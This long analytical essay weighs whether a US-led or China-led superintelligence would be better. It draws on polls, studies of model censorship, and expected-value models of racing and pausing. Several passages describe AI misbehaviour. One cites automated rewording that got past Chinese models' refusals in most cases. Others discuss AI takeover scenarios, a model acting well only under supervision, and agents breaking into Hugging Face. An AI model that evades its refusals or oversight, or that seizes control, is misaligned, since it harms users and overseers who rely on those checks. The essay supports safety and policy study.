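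Both countries have mixed records. The US government estimates that an American programme begun in 2003 to treat HIV, mostly in Africa, has saved about 25 million lives. But in 2025 the Trump administration closed the agency that delivered most American aid. The Charities Aid Foundation estimated in 2016 that Americans gave 1.44 per cent of GDP to charity and Chinese people 0.03 per cent, the lowest of 24 countries. China has built roads, ports and power stations in poor countries, though mostly with loans. Its companies also let anyone download many of their best AI models, which benefits countries that could not build their own.

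Even a fairly selfish dominant power might give away a great deal if it became rich enough. The United States spent about 0.24 per cent of its national income on foreign aid in 2023. If its economy grew 100-fold from today's level of about $30 trillion, the same share would be about $7 trillion a year, or roughly $900 for every person outside the country. That is close to the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day. But nobody could make the dominant power keep paying, and it could withhold the money from countries that displeased it.

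Recent polls suggest that the world does not trust either country very much. Ray, Vigers and Ritter, in *China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings*, report Gallup's results from more than 130 countries in 2025:

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Median approval of leadership | 36% | 31% |
| Median disapproval | 37% | 48% |
| Median net approval | −1 | −15 |
| Share of countries leaning towards it | 54% | 16% |
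| Share strongly aligned with it | 8% | 5% |

China's lead was its widest in nearly 20 years, but it came more from falling American ratings than from rising Chinese ones. In Germany, approval of American leadership fell by 39 points in a year. In 45 per cent of countries, more people disapproved than approved of each power. Gallup finished these interviews before the United States withdrew from 66 international organisations in January 2026 and went to war with Iran in February.

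Newer surveys show a similar pattern. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 36 countries from February to May and found that people in most of them saw China more positively than the United States. A median of 23 per cent had confidence in Trump to do the right thing in world affairs, fewer than had confidence in Xi. Late in his presidency, Joe Biden had scored higher than Xi in most countries.

Neither poll asked about AI, and people can approve of a country's leaders without wanting them to run the world. Still, the results undermine the assumption that most people outside China would obviously prefer American dominance. They also show that the American rating depends heavily on who is president, so a foreigner who preferred the United States under one president might not under the next. Gallup's figure for the United States has moved between 30 and 49 per cent since the mid-2000s, while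 China's has mostly stayed in the low 30s.

### What Chinese models refuse to do

Today's models offer some direct evidence about whose interests AI serves. Chinese rules issued in 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that might undermine the state or national unity. Companies must pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public.

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models released between 2023 and 2025. Asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10 to 60 per cent of the questions, and the others refused 0 to 3 per cent. Some answers were false, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. The gap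 was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so general caution or weaker technology cannot fully explain it. The Chinese model that refused least was also the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect.

A more careful experiment changed only the place names in a request. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, such as writing a statement or organising a petition. They set the same request in China, in a foreign democracy or in an invented place. These are the refusal rates in English:

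| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| Four American models | 23% | 0% | 0% |

The Chinese model Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it refused and pointed the user to official channels. The American models were also more cautious about China, though far less so.

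The Chinese models refused 54 per cent of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, but only 42 per cent of requests to criticise it without organising anybody. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors often left criticism alone and removed posts that might bring people together. The pattern gives some support to the idea that a CCP with nothing to fear might relax, because censorship seems to increase with the threat. However, 42 per cent is still a high refusal rate for criticism alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that companies may censor more than the state needs, because they risk punishment for allowing too much.

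In Chinese, the difference between requests about China and about other countries was much smaller, but the models more often avoided helping without openly refusing, which a test that counted only refusals would not detect. They did this in 23 per cent of their political answers, compared with 2 per cent in English.

The restrictions can also spread abroad through the models. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites 2025 research that found that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 persisted across languages and passed to other models trained on its outputs. A foreign company could therefore unintentionally sell a product with Beijing's restrictions.

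### The politics of American models

American models have political leanings too, but these do not match the US government's views. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports that studies have consistently found most leading models to be left of centre. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites one study that placed 96 per cent of models in the libertarian-left quarter of a political map, and another in which models agreed with left-wing parties in Germany's 2025 election more than 75 per cent of the time. Such results depend heavily on the questions asked, as that paper's title suggests.

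xAI's Grok is a partial exception. Some tests place it with the left-leaning majority, while another found it to be the only right-leaning model of eight. xAI also uses its model to write an encyclopedia, Grokipedia, which began in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) notes that Wikipedia's many editors can correct one another, whereas Grokipedia has a single author whose leanings a company can adjust. Other AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, and it has not reviewed users' edits since about April. In the United States, then, a company's owner may have more influence over a model's politics than the government has.

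The US government is trying to gain some influence over what language models say. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order is much narrower than China's rules because it covers only the government's own purchases, not what companies offer the public. But officials decide what counts as neutral, and a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to please them.

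Commercial models may also protect foreign rulers. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026), the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked ten models to write material critical of governments and leaders around the world. The models refused 34 per cent of requests about repressive countries and 14 per cent about freer ones. People who live under repressive governments probably need such help most. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models and found some censorship in every group. Most of it suited the provider's audience at home. But the evidence that models systematically protect their home government is much stronger for Chinese models than for Western ones.

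### Where the leanings come from

Chinese and American models give similar answers to ordinary moral questions. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave ten models from each country two surveys that thousands of Chinese and American people had answered. One measured values such as loyalty, fairness and respect for authority, and the other asked whether actions such as divorce and euthanasia could be justified. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, made only a small difference. The surveys left out questions about political systems, so a model could answer like Americans on divorce and still follow the CCP's line on Taiwan.

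Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, then give it further training, called post-training, to make it behave as they want. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven small models before and after post-training. They gave the models disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Before post-training, six of the seven were close to neutral. Afterwards, six of the seven had moved in the direction one would expect from where their developers were based. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

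That was an extreme case. The other three Chinese models ended up near neutral or slightly against China. With only seven models, a split of six to one could easily be chance. All were small enough to run on a single graphics card, so larger models may differ.

The text a model is trained on matters as well. Waight, Yang and colleagues found in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026) that 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents in a large public training set matched state-controlled media, about 41 times the share that matched Chinese Wikipedia. When they trained an American model further on as few as 6,400 such documents, its answers in Chinese became more favourable to the Chinese government nearly 80 per cent of the time. They also found that across 37 countries, models gave more favourable answers about governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

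The two findings are compatible, since Bladon and Bent asked models to choose between countries, while Waight and colleagues looked at how models describe governments in different languages. Together they suggest that a state can influence AI both by telling its own companies how to train their models and by filling the internet with its views, which then reach foreign models too. Beijing might have some influence over an American superintelligence through such online content, though American developers could counteract it in post-training if they noticed.

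### Whether any of this applies to superintelligence

These studies mostly measure what companies let the public do with AI. A government with a superintelligence would probably use a version without those limits. Kimi's refusal to help with a petition in China is useful evidence of how Chinese citizens might live with AI, but it is almost no evidence of which orders the army's version would obey.

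The limits are also easy to get around. Liu and colleagues used an automated search to reword requests that the Chinese models had refused in English, and got the help they wanted in 74.5 per cent of cases. A far more capable system might enforce the CCP's restrictions much better, because it could recognise what a user was trying to do however the request was worded. It might instead recognise that a restriction made no sense, and nobody has a good way of predicting which would happen.

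If superintelligent systems obey their owners, the moral opinions that Haslett and colleagues measured will hardly matter. They would matter much more if developers gave the systems lasting principles of their own and allowed them to refuse orders. Chinese and American AI might then behave more alike than the two governments do. But post-training can change a model's leanings quickly, as the Qwen result shows, so whoever controls post-training when superintelligence arrives could replace those principles. The CCP already claims the legal power to do this for political content. In the United States, a few companies still hold most of that power, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that the government wants more of it.

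## Whether a singularity led by a rival power would be desirable

A person who would welcome a singularity led by one government might dread one led by another. Whether they should want a singularity at all then depends on which country is likely to lead, how bad it would be if the wrong country led, how easily people could lose control of AI, and how good life would be if nobody built superintelligence for now.

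### Four outcomes

One way to compare the possibilities is to put a value on each outcome:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| The preferred power leads and controls its AI | 1 |
| A rival leads and controls its AI | *v* |
| People lose control of AI | 0 |
| No singularity happens for now | *N* |

The 1 and the 0 only fix the scale. If *v* is 0.8, the rival's success would be nearly as good as the preferred power's. If *v* is negative, it would be worse than losing control of AI. (In the race model, *v* is 1 minus enmity.)

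A prosperous and peaceful rival would make *v* high, since a cure for cancer works equally well whichever country discovers it. A rival that kept the benefits or bullied its neighbours would make *v* lower. A militarily dominant and repressive rival could make *v* negative, especially if nobody could ever remove it from power.

Nobody knows in advance which kind of rival it would be, so *v* has to be a probability-weighted average. Suppose someone sees a 60 per cent chance that the rival would be prosperous and peaceful, worth 0.9; a 30 per cent chance that it would coerce other countries, worth 0.3; and a 10 per cent chance of a permanent world tyranny, worth −1. Then *v* is 0.54 + 0.09 − 0.10, or 0.53.

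When people say that a Chinese win would be worse, they usually mean that *v* is low. A commenter in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* worried mainly about a less valuable far future, and much less about a higher chance of an AI takeover. But *v* depends on who is judging. A citizen of neither country, who started the discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, did not find it obvious which side to cheer for, which amounts to a *v* close to 1.

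Whether a singularity led by a rival power would be desirable also depends on when it happens. One commenter on *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a June 2026 essay, thought a controllable Chinese superintelligence might be no worse than a nationalised American one under the current administration, but expected the next administration to be better.

### When racing pays

The following numbers are invented, and only illustrate the method. Without racing, the chance of losing control is 15 per cent. If people keep control, the preferred power has a 70 per cent chance of leading. Racing raises its chance of leading to 85 per cent, but also raises the chance of losing control to 25 per cent. The expected values are:

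```
without racing = 0.85 × (0.70 + 0.30v) = 0.595  + 0.255v
with racing    = 0.75 × (0.85 + 0.15v) = 0.6375 + 0.1125v
```

Racing is better if 0.6375 + 0.1125*v* is greater than 0.595 + 0.255*v*. Subtracting 0.595 and 0.1125*v* from both sides leaves 0.0425 greater than 0.1425*v*, so racing is better only if *v* is below about 0.30, meaning that the rival's victory would be at least about 70 per cent less valuable than the preferred power's. Racing makes the rival less likely to win, which matters little if its victory would be nearly as good, and raises the chance of losing everything by 10 percentage points.

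The answer depends heavily on that 10 per cent. If racing raised the chance of losing control only to 20 per cent, it would be worthwhile whenever *v* was below 0.63. At 30 per cent, it would be worthwhile only if *v* was negative. Two people can therefore agree about the Chinese government and still disagree about racing, because one expects racing to add 5 percentage points of risk and the other expects 15.

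Winning the race may also be worth less than it seems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a country has a decisive strategic advantage only if someone there still controls its leading AI. The intelligence explosion that might create such an advantage also makes losing control more likely. Once they adjust the payoffs for this, racing is no longer a dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the rival does).

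### Whether the singularity itself is worth wanting

The same formulas give the value of a singularity for different views of the rival:

| *v* | Without racing | With racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| −0.5 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

Someone who sets *N* at 0.6 would want the singularity if *v* were 0.8 but not if *v* were −0.5. In the second case, racing is the better way to have a singularity, but it is still worth slightly less than having none.

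For values of *v* in between, the answer can depend on whether the preferred power races. If *v* is −0.2, a singularity is worth about 0.54 without racing and 0.62 with it, so this person would want one only if their own side raced. Fear of a rival can therefore lead people to demand either going faster or stopping, depending on small changes in the numbers.

### What waiting costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) suggests that *N* is far below 0.6, at least when counting only the interests of people now alive. The paper assumes that they have about 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence able to stop ageing would give them about 1,400. Launching the superintelligence at once would increase their life expectancy if the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 per cent, because 3 per cent of 1,400 years is about 40. If 1,400 years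 counts as 1 and immediate death as 0, *N* is about 0.03. Even with *v* at −0.5, the singularity in the invented example is worth many times that.

Bostrom leaves aside which country's citizens would benefit most, but his basic formula includes quality of life, so it can show what difference a bad leader would make. If each year under the rival was worth only 30 per cent as much as a year today, the highest acceptable risk would fall only to about 90 per cent, because people would live so many more years. But if life under the rival was worse than no life at all, no level of risk would be acceptable, and living for 1,400 years would make things worse.

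Waiting can still be worthwhile if safety research uses the time well. In Bostrom's simplest model of timing, the best delay depends on the risk at the start and on how much of it safety research removes each year:

| Risk at the start | Share removed each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | None | 15% |
| 15% | 20% | 1.9 years | 10% |
| 15% | 50% | 2.1 years | 3% |
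| 25% | 20% | 4.2 years | 10% |

When safety research is very slow, waiting loses more years of life to ordinary deaths than it saves. In a more detailed version of the model, the best time to pause is late, once AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers could then study the real system. The best pause often lasts a few months or a few years. A rival would be most tempted to catch up during such a pause.

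People who count future generations would accept much longer delays, since extinction would prevent all of those lives. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, on this view, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves future generations out. In the online discussion of the paper, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom calls its viewpoint one possible component of a fuller ethical view. A critic there still expected people to quote the paper as a general case for speed. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, reads it as mostly in favour of rushing, and in *Full speed ahead* (2026) he calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

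Bostrom's calculation is useful against the view that the present is free of risk, since about 170,000 people die every day. But it is a poor guide to *N* for someone who mainly fears a permanent tyranny, which would harm people long after everyone now alive would otherwise have died.

### Whether anyone can choose to wait

No single government can choose *N*. In 2023 an open letter asked every laboratory for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and none paused. A government could force its own companies to stop, but other countries would carry on.

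In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models what happens if the leader halts while a follower six months behind continues. Early on, the follower gets 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. It gets fewer of these ideas as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months rather than six to catch up. After that, the only effect of the halt is that the follower leads instead.

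Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on *v*. Suppose the preferred power delays alone, which cuts the chance of losing control from 15 to 5 per cent but also cuts its own chance of leading from 70 to 50 per cent. If *v* is 0.8, the expected value rises from 0.80 to 0.86. If *v* is −0.5, it falls from 0.47 to 0.24. People who most fear a rival's singularity have the strongest reason to want no singularity at all, but they would also lose the most if their own country stopped alone.

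Even this example may overstate the benefit of delay, because the rival might use the time less carefully. In some of Gan's simulations, rules that made the leader's development safer made the world more dangerous, because they slowed the leader at a late stage, when the follower could catch up and both countries had very capable AI.

"For now" also matters because, unless people give up superintelligence for good, *N* includes the chance that somebody, possibly the rival, builds it later. If a delay cut the chance of losing control to 5 per cent but left each country's chance of leading unchanged, the later singularity would be worth only 0.52 at a *v* of −0.5. Someone who sets *N* at 0.6 regardless of *v* is assuming that the extra years are good in themselves or that they would improve the odds in some other way, for instance because the rival's government might become milder or other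 countries might learn to defend themselves.

Bostrom lists many other ways for a pause to go wrong. Work might move underground or to less cooperative states. An exemption for national security might shift AI from civilian companies to the armed forces, with less public oversight and a greater danger of coups. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require a control system that later turned totalitarian, which is what many supporters of a ban fear from a rival. A short pause might also become permanent, because there would always be some reason to delay the launch. Bostrom does not estimate how likely these outcomes are.

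### Whether tyranny can be worse than extinction

Much depends on whether *v* can fall below zero. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. Most people want to go on living even under very brutal governments. A tyranny might also soften or collapse, while extinction is permanent.

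But advanced AI might also remove the usual limits on tyranny. If rulers could prevent revolt and keep their victims alive, the suffering could last for centuries. Even a small chance of this can dominate the calculation. In the earlier average, a 10 per cent chance of a world tyranny worth −1 gave a *v* of 0.53. If the tyranny were worth −5, *v* would be 0.13, low enough to make racing worthwhile in the invented example.

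Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, compares a person or small group using AI to seize the world with an AI system seizing it by itself. He leans towards thinking the human takeover would be worse, though he calls the piece a rough research note. He first compares the average human with the average AI. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, he argues, whereas developers try to reward AI for kindness and honesty and can watch its behaviour much more closely than a society can watch its members.

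But neither usurper would be typical. An AI that took over would have escaped its developers' control, so its training must have failed in at least one important way. Davidson thinks the training might have failed only to make the AI accept control, and left its other values fairly good. A human who took over would probably be unusually self-obsessed, and might be vengeful or sadistic. An AI with strange goals might kill people who were in its way, but it would have little reason to torment them.

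Davidson also gives reasons to doubt this conclusion. Future training will probably rely more on automated tasks that reward productivity and less on conversations that reward kindness. An AI with the resulting values might use the future for something worthless to people. A human ruler who already had everything might have less reason to mistreat anyone. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that researchers had discussed the question and concluded that a human takeover was probably better on average.

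The argument about malice is the most persuasive part of Davidson's case, because some humans are known to want others to suffer and AIs are not. The argument from the good behavior of today's models is weaker, because they behave well under supervision and nobody would supervise an AI in charge of the world.

None of this directly compares China with the United States. Davidson is writing about a takeover by one person or a small group, and a dominant state with many officials and competing interests might be much milder. Rendall and colleagues also warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States, so the preferred power's success may be worth less than 1. If it had a 20 per cent chance of ending in a tyranny worth −0.5, its average value would be 0.7. Racing would then be worthwhile only if *v* was below 0.21, instead of 0.30.

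### Whether losing control should count as zero

Losing control of AI would not necessarily kill everyone, and Bostrom considers it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would. Such a system might leave people alive with less power, or create a good deal of value by human standards, as Davidson suggests. The outcome could also be worse than a quick death. If *L* is the value of losing control, racing is the better choice in the invented example when *v* is below roughly 0.30 + 0.70*L*.

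If *L* is 0.2, that limit rises to 0.44, so racing looks better. If *L* is −1, the limit falls to −0.40. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses similar payoffs to examine whether self-interest could lead two countries to a moratorium. In the paper, a safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth between 0 and 1, and losing control can do more harm than winning does good. In the invented example, racing would never pay if *L* were −1 and *v* could not fall below zero.

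Davidson's argument can support racing against a foreign dictator, because it makes an AI takeover look less terrible compared with the dictator's rule. But someone who accepts the argument should also worry more about who controls the AI if their own side wins.

### Changing a lead by months

Few decisions determine whether a singularity is American or Chinese. A law or an export rule usually changes the lead by only a few months, which tends to be worth much less than the difference between 1 and *v*.

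Suppose a policy adds three months to the preferred power's lead and raises its chance of leading from 70 to 73 per cent. If *v* is 0.8, the policy stops being worthwhile once it adds half a percentage point to the chance of losing control. The limit is about 2 points if *v* is 0.3, and about 6 if *v* is −0.5. Even someone with a very low opinion of the rival should therefore refuse to take large extra risks for a few months' lead. A policy that also made the leader safer would be worthwhile on both counts.

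Export policy can change the size of a lead much more than safety rules can. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten cited projections that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without smuggling, or 10 times as much with it. Large legal sales of advanced chips would have cut the advantage to about twofold. If a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years, as the essay assumes, a twofold advantage gives four to seven months. The United States would still be ahead of China.

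*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Washington research organisation IAPS, points out that reaching superintelligence a week earlier would not by itself make the United States supreme. That would depend on the size of the gap in ability. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the Oxford philosopher's views, warns that rapid self-improvement could soon put the first laboratory to achieve it many years ahead in effect. A lead of a few months would then matter much more than it does today, but the laboratory would also be moving fastest when it most needed to be careful.

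The leader can also spend its months of lead on safety. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, imagines a company that does only safety research for a year, then resumes development and finishes 12 months late. Its computing power doubles every six months, so it has four times as much when it resumes. It can then follow its original development plan with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest to continue the safety work. In Gan's scenario, this kind of plan leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed.

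Those percentages are assumptions and results of a scenario, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. But they show how a delay could matter more than who wins. If the preferred power were certain to win at full speed, the expected value would be 0.25. If the rival were certain to win but took the same care as the patient company, the expected value would be 0.92*v*, which is higher whenever *v* is above about 0.27.

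### An agreed slower pace

An agreement by both countries to slow down could allow more time for safety work without giving the rival the lead. If it cut the chance of losing control to 5 per cent and left the preferred power with a 70 per cent chance of leading, it would be better than racing unless *v* were below about −0.16. Many people who would race rather than hold back alone should therefore prefer an agreement, if they can trust it. Another commenter on *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* complained that supporters of racing rarely treat it as a regrettable last resort.

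The countries would find it hard to trust each other, because each would still gain from cheating. Seeing the rival as less threatening could even make cheating more tempting. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* explains that a government that thinks defeat would be bearable has less to fear from breaking an agreement and then losing the race.

The temptation would also grow with time. During a pause, both countries would keep adding chips, so a secret project could reach the agreed limit and pass it sooner. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but less than six after two years. Each country would have less time to respond to cheating, and would need to spend more on monitoring to prevent it. These are the lengths of time for which both countries would still find cooperation worthwhile:

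| Conditions | How long cooperation lasts |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Basic example with monitoring at half the cost | 31.8 months |

Doubling the cost of monitoring in the basic example would prevent an agreement from the start. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a much longer pause, from 2035 to 2040, which would need cheaper monitoring or faster responses than in any of these cases. Bostrom suggests a more modest pause. If the two countries are level when dangerous systems are close, they could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors confirming that the biggest data centres were idle.

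Ord thinks an agreement not to build superintelligence is more plausible than most people assume, though the talks of 2026 have not come near one. If progress is gradual, governments will be able to see the danger in existing systems rather than having to imagine it. If Gan is right, though, waiting for that evidence could make an agreement harder to enforce, because the United States may lose its large lead over China in chips. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

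## Why writers reach opposite conclusions

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies slow down while the United States kept restricting China's access to advanced chips. Critics soon attacked the plan from opposite sides. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with President Trump that winning is what matters. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan a "Cold War playbook", according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

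Disputes like this arise mostly because writers answer six questions differently: how likely people are to lose control of AI, how fast it will arrive and spread, whether a lead is decisive, how the CCP would behave, how far anyone can trust American institutions, and how much distant generations count. Changing one answer can reverse a writer's conclusion even if the other five stay the same.

### Three doctrines

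*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts by what they expect AI to do to the world. Under the dominance doctrine, whoever first develops superintelligence controls it and gains overwhelming power over everyone else. Under the extinction doctrine, people lose control of superintelligence and then die out or permanently lose their power. Under the milder replacement doctrine, AI takes over much of human work and speeds up science, but countries and economies carry on in a recognisable form.

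People who hold the dominance doctrine and people who hold the extinction doctrine both expect superintelligence soon, and both think nobody could control one that developers had failed to align. They disagree about whether developers will solve alignment in time. Someone who changed their mind about that technical question could go from wanting to win the race to wanting to stop it.

The same facts therefore support different policies:

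| Fact | Dominance | Extinction | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models are about half a year behind | The lead is small enough to lose, so speed up | Both countries are near the danger, so both must stop | This is normal competition, so sell more and adopt faster |
| China is short of advanced chips | Keep it short of them | Use chips to enforce a worldwide limit | Sell it American chips |
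| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Improve security, but stay ahead | Stronger agents will do worse | Engineers and courts can deal with it |

American export policy has followed this pattern. Fear of an early and decisive AGI helped bring about Biden's controls on chips, but several of Trump's officials thought AGI was not close, Transformer reports. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology rather than Chinese, and on that definition selling chips to China can help. Both administrations wanted to beat China. (The Trump administration has since tightened some of its rules again.)

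Amadori and colleagues do not count how many experts hold each doctrine, and they acknowledge that many people hedge. They quote Amodei in support of all three doctrines. He has written that China could take a commanding lead through AI, put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, and described a future in which AI cures diseases without overturning the political order. His percentage includes misuse and conflict between states, so it is not comparable with estimates of the chance of human extinction from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (over 95 per cent) and the AI scientist Yann LeCun (zero). Two of the paper's four authors work for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, but the classification is useful even to readers who do not share their worry.

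### Competition and caution

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drew a related distinction in 2021 between a "competition" frame and a "caution" frame. In the competition frame, the main question is who will control the technology, so people try to help the right country or company develop it first. In the caution frame, the main danger is that haste leaves everybody worse off, so people try to slow down and cooperate. A frame, unlike a doctrine's forecast, is a choice about which danger to concentrate on. Someone can fear extinction and still think mainly about competition if they expect the rival to be more careless.

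Karnofsky saw some merit in both frames but expected people to overrate competition. He thought most people find it easier to get excited about good guys beating bad guys than about avoiding a disaster nobody intended, and that they tend to be too sure who the good guys are. He also thought competitive work, such as speeding up a favoured company's research, is often exciting and well paid, while work to slow things down seldom is. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, where this last incentive is probably strong.

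### Where each writer stands

Leopold Aschenbrenner belongs firmly in the competition frame. He thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive, because it could be the difference between roughly human-level AI and AI well beyond that level. But in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he says the United States should offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. China would accept limits on superintelligence, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs.

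Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, would build an American lead and use part of that lead for safety. Aschenbrenner would do the same if necessary, so they differ mainly in emphasis. Both plans depend on the US government being willing to give up some of an advantage it worked hard to get.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the builder's nationality does not matter. They think nobody can reliably give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend with present methods, so it would kill everyone whether a careful American laboratory or a careless Chinese one built it. They favour a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, backed by force if necessary.

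Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, calls the contest a suicide race because both sides lose if either finishes. He thinks stopping it would require little trust, because neither Washington nor Beijing wants to lose power to a machine. Each therefore has a selfish reason to restrain its own companies and build narrower AI tools instead.

Rendall and colleagues are less certain of disaster, but they also think racing defeats its own purpose. The United States might lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of AI, and they think losing control would be the worst. They want the United States to share whatever it learns about alignment, even with China, as it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence, which is a good argument for sharing safety methods,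 though a method that makes AI more obedient could also make it more useful to an army.

Others see little difference between the two powers. They accept that the CCP is repressive, but they doubt that an American president with an obedient superintelligence would give it up. They also argue that the United States could use AI to automate its sanctions until opposing its policies became financially impossible. It has already sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court and a UN investigator. Some of these writers also cite Victor Shih's argument that the CCP's fear of losing power would make it quick to shut down a dangerous AI.

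This table places the main positions on five of the six premises:

| Position | Loss of control | Speed | A lead | The CCP | US institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Serious but solvable | Very fast | Decisive within months | Would impose lasting dictatorship | Fit to take charge |
| Amodei in 2026 | Careful work can make it unlikely | Already accelerating | Could bring military dominance | Would be reckless and coercive | Need new laws |
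| Buchanan | Serious enough to spend time on | A few years | Buys security and time | Should not lead | Can use the time well |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Nearly certain | Hard to predict | Worthless | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Tegmark | The likely result of a race | A few years | Worthless without control | Wants to keep control too | Should regulate now |
| Rendall and colleagues | A grave possibility | Perhaps explosive | Uncertain, and a cause of war | Not clearly racing | Might empower a dictator |
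| Those who see little difference | A major worry | Varies | Varies | Repressive, but may slow down | Could fail too |
| Sacks | A minor worry | Gradual | A share of the market | A commercial rival | Should regulate lightly |

This section leaves out concern for distant generations because few of these writers rely on it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't need to, because they expect everyone now alive to die. Caring about the distant future also does not clearly favour either frame, since it strengthens both the case for caution to avoid extinction and the case for competing to prevent a permanent dictatorship.

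### How Amodei's position changed

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei wrote mainly about what AI could do for health and prosperity, but also proposed an "entente" of democracies. According to Transformer, its members would scale up quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then become democratic and receive the economic benefits, or face a superior military. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

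By January 2026, when Amodei (2026) published *The Adolescence of Technology*, he was writing mostly about risks. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes his argument that nobody should give China's AI industry a "giant boost", because China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity and the critical period would probably fall within those years. He also wanted laws to stop democracies from abusing AI against their own citizens, whereas in the 2024 plan the main threat to freedom came from outside.

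The larger change came in September, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown him how a large group of agents could go wrong. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet. He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't have learned much about alignment from such weak models. With the models of 2026, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

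Amodei's plan was first to have outside evaluators work inside AI companies, then to have companies in democracies agree on safety standards and a slower pace, and finally to have democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. But as Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*, he thought democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei expects Chinese projects to run the risks of misalignment that American companies are trying to prevent. He argues that even if Chinese projects avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

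In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still rejects a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He now wants Congress to let the government block the training or use of a model when its abilities exceed what its safeguards can handle. He also wants to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in foreign data centres. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his reasoning that tighter export controls would preserve the American lead and so allow companies to be careful.

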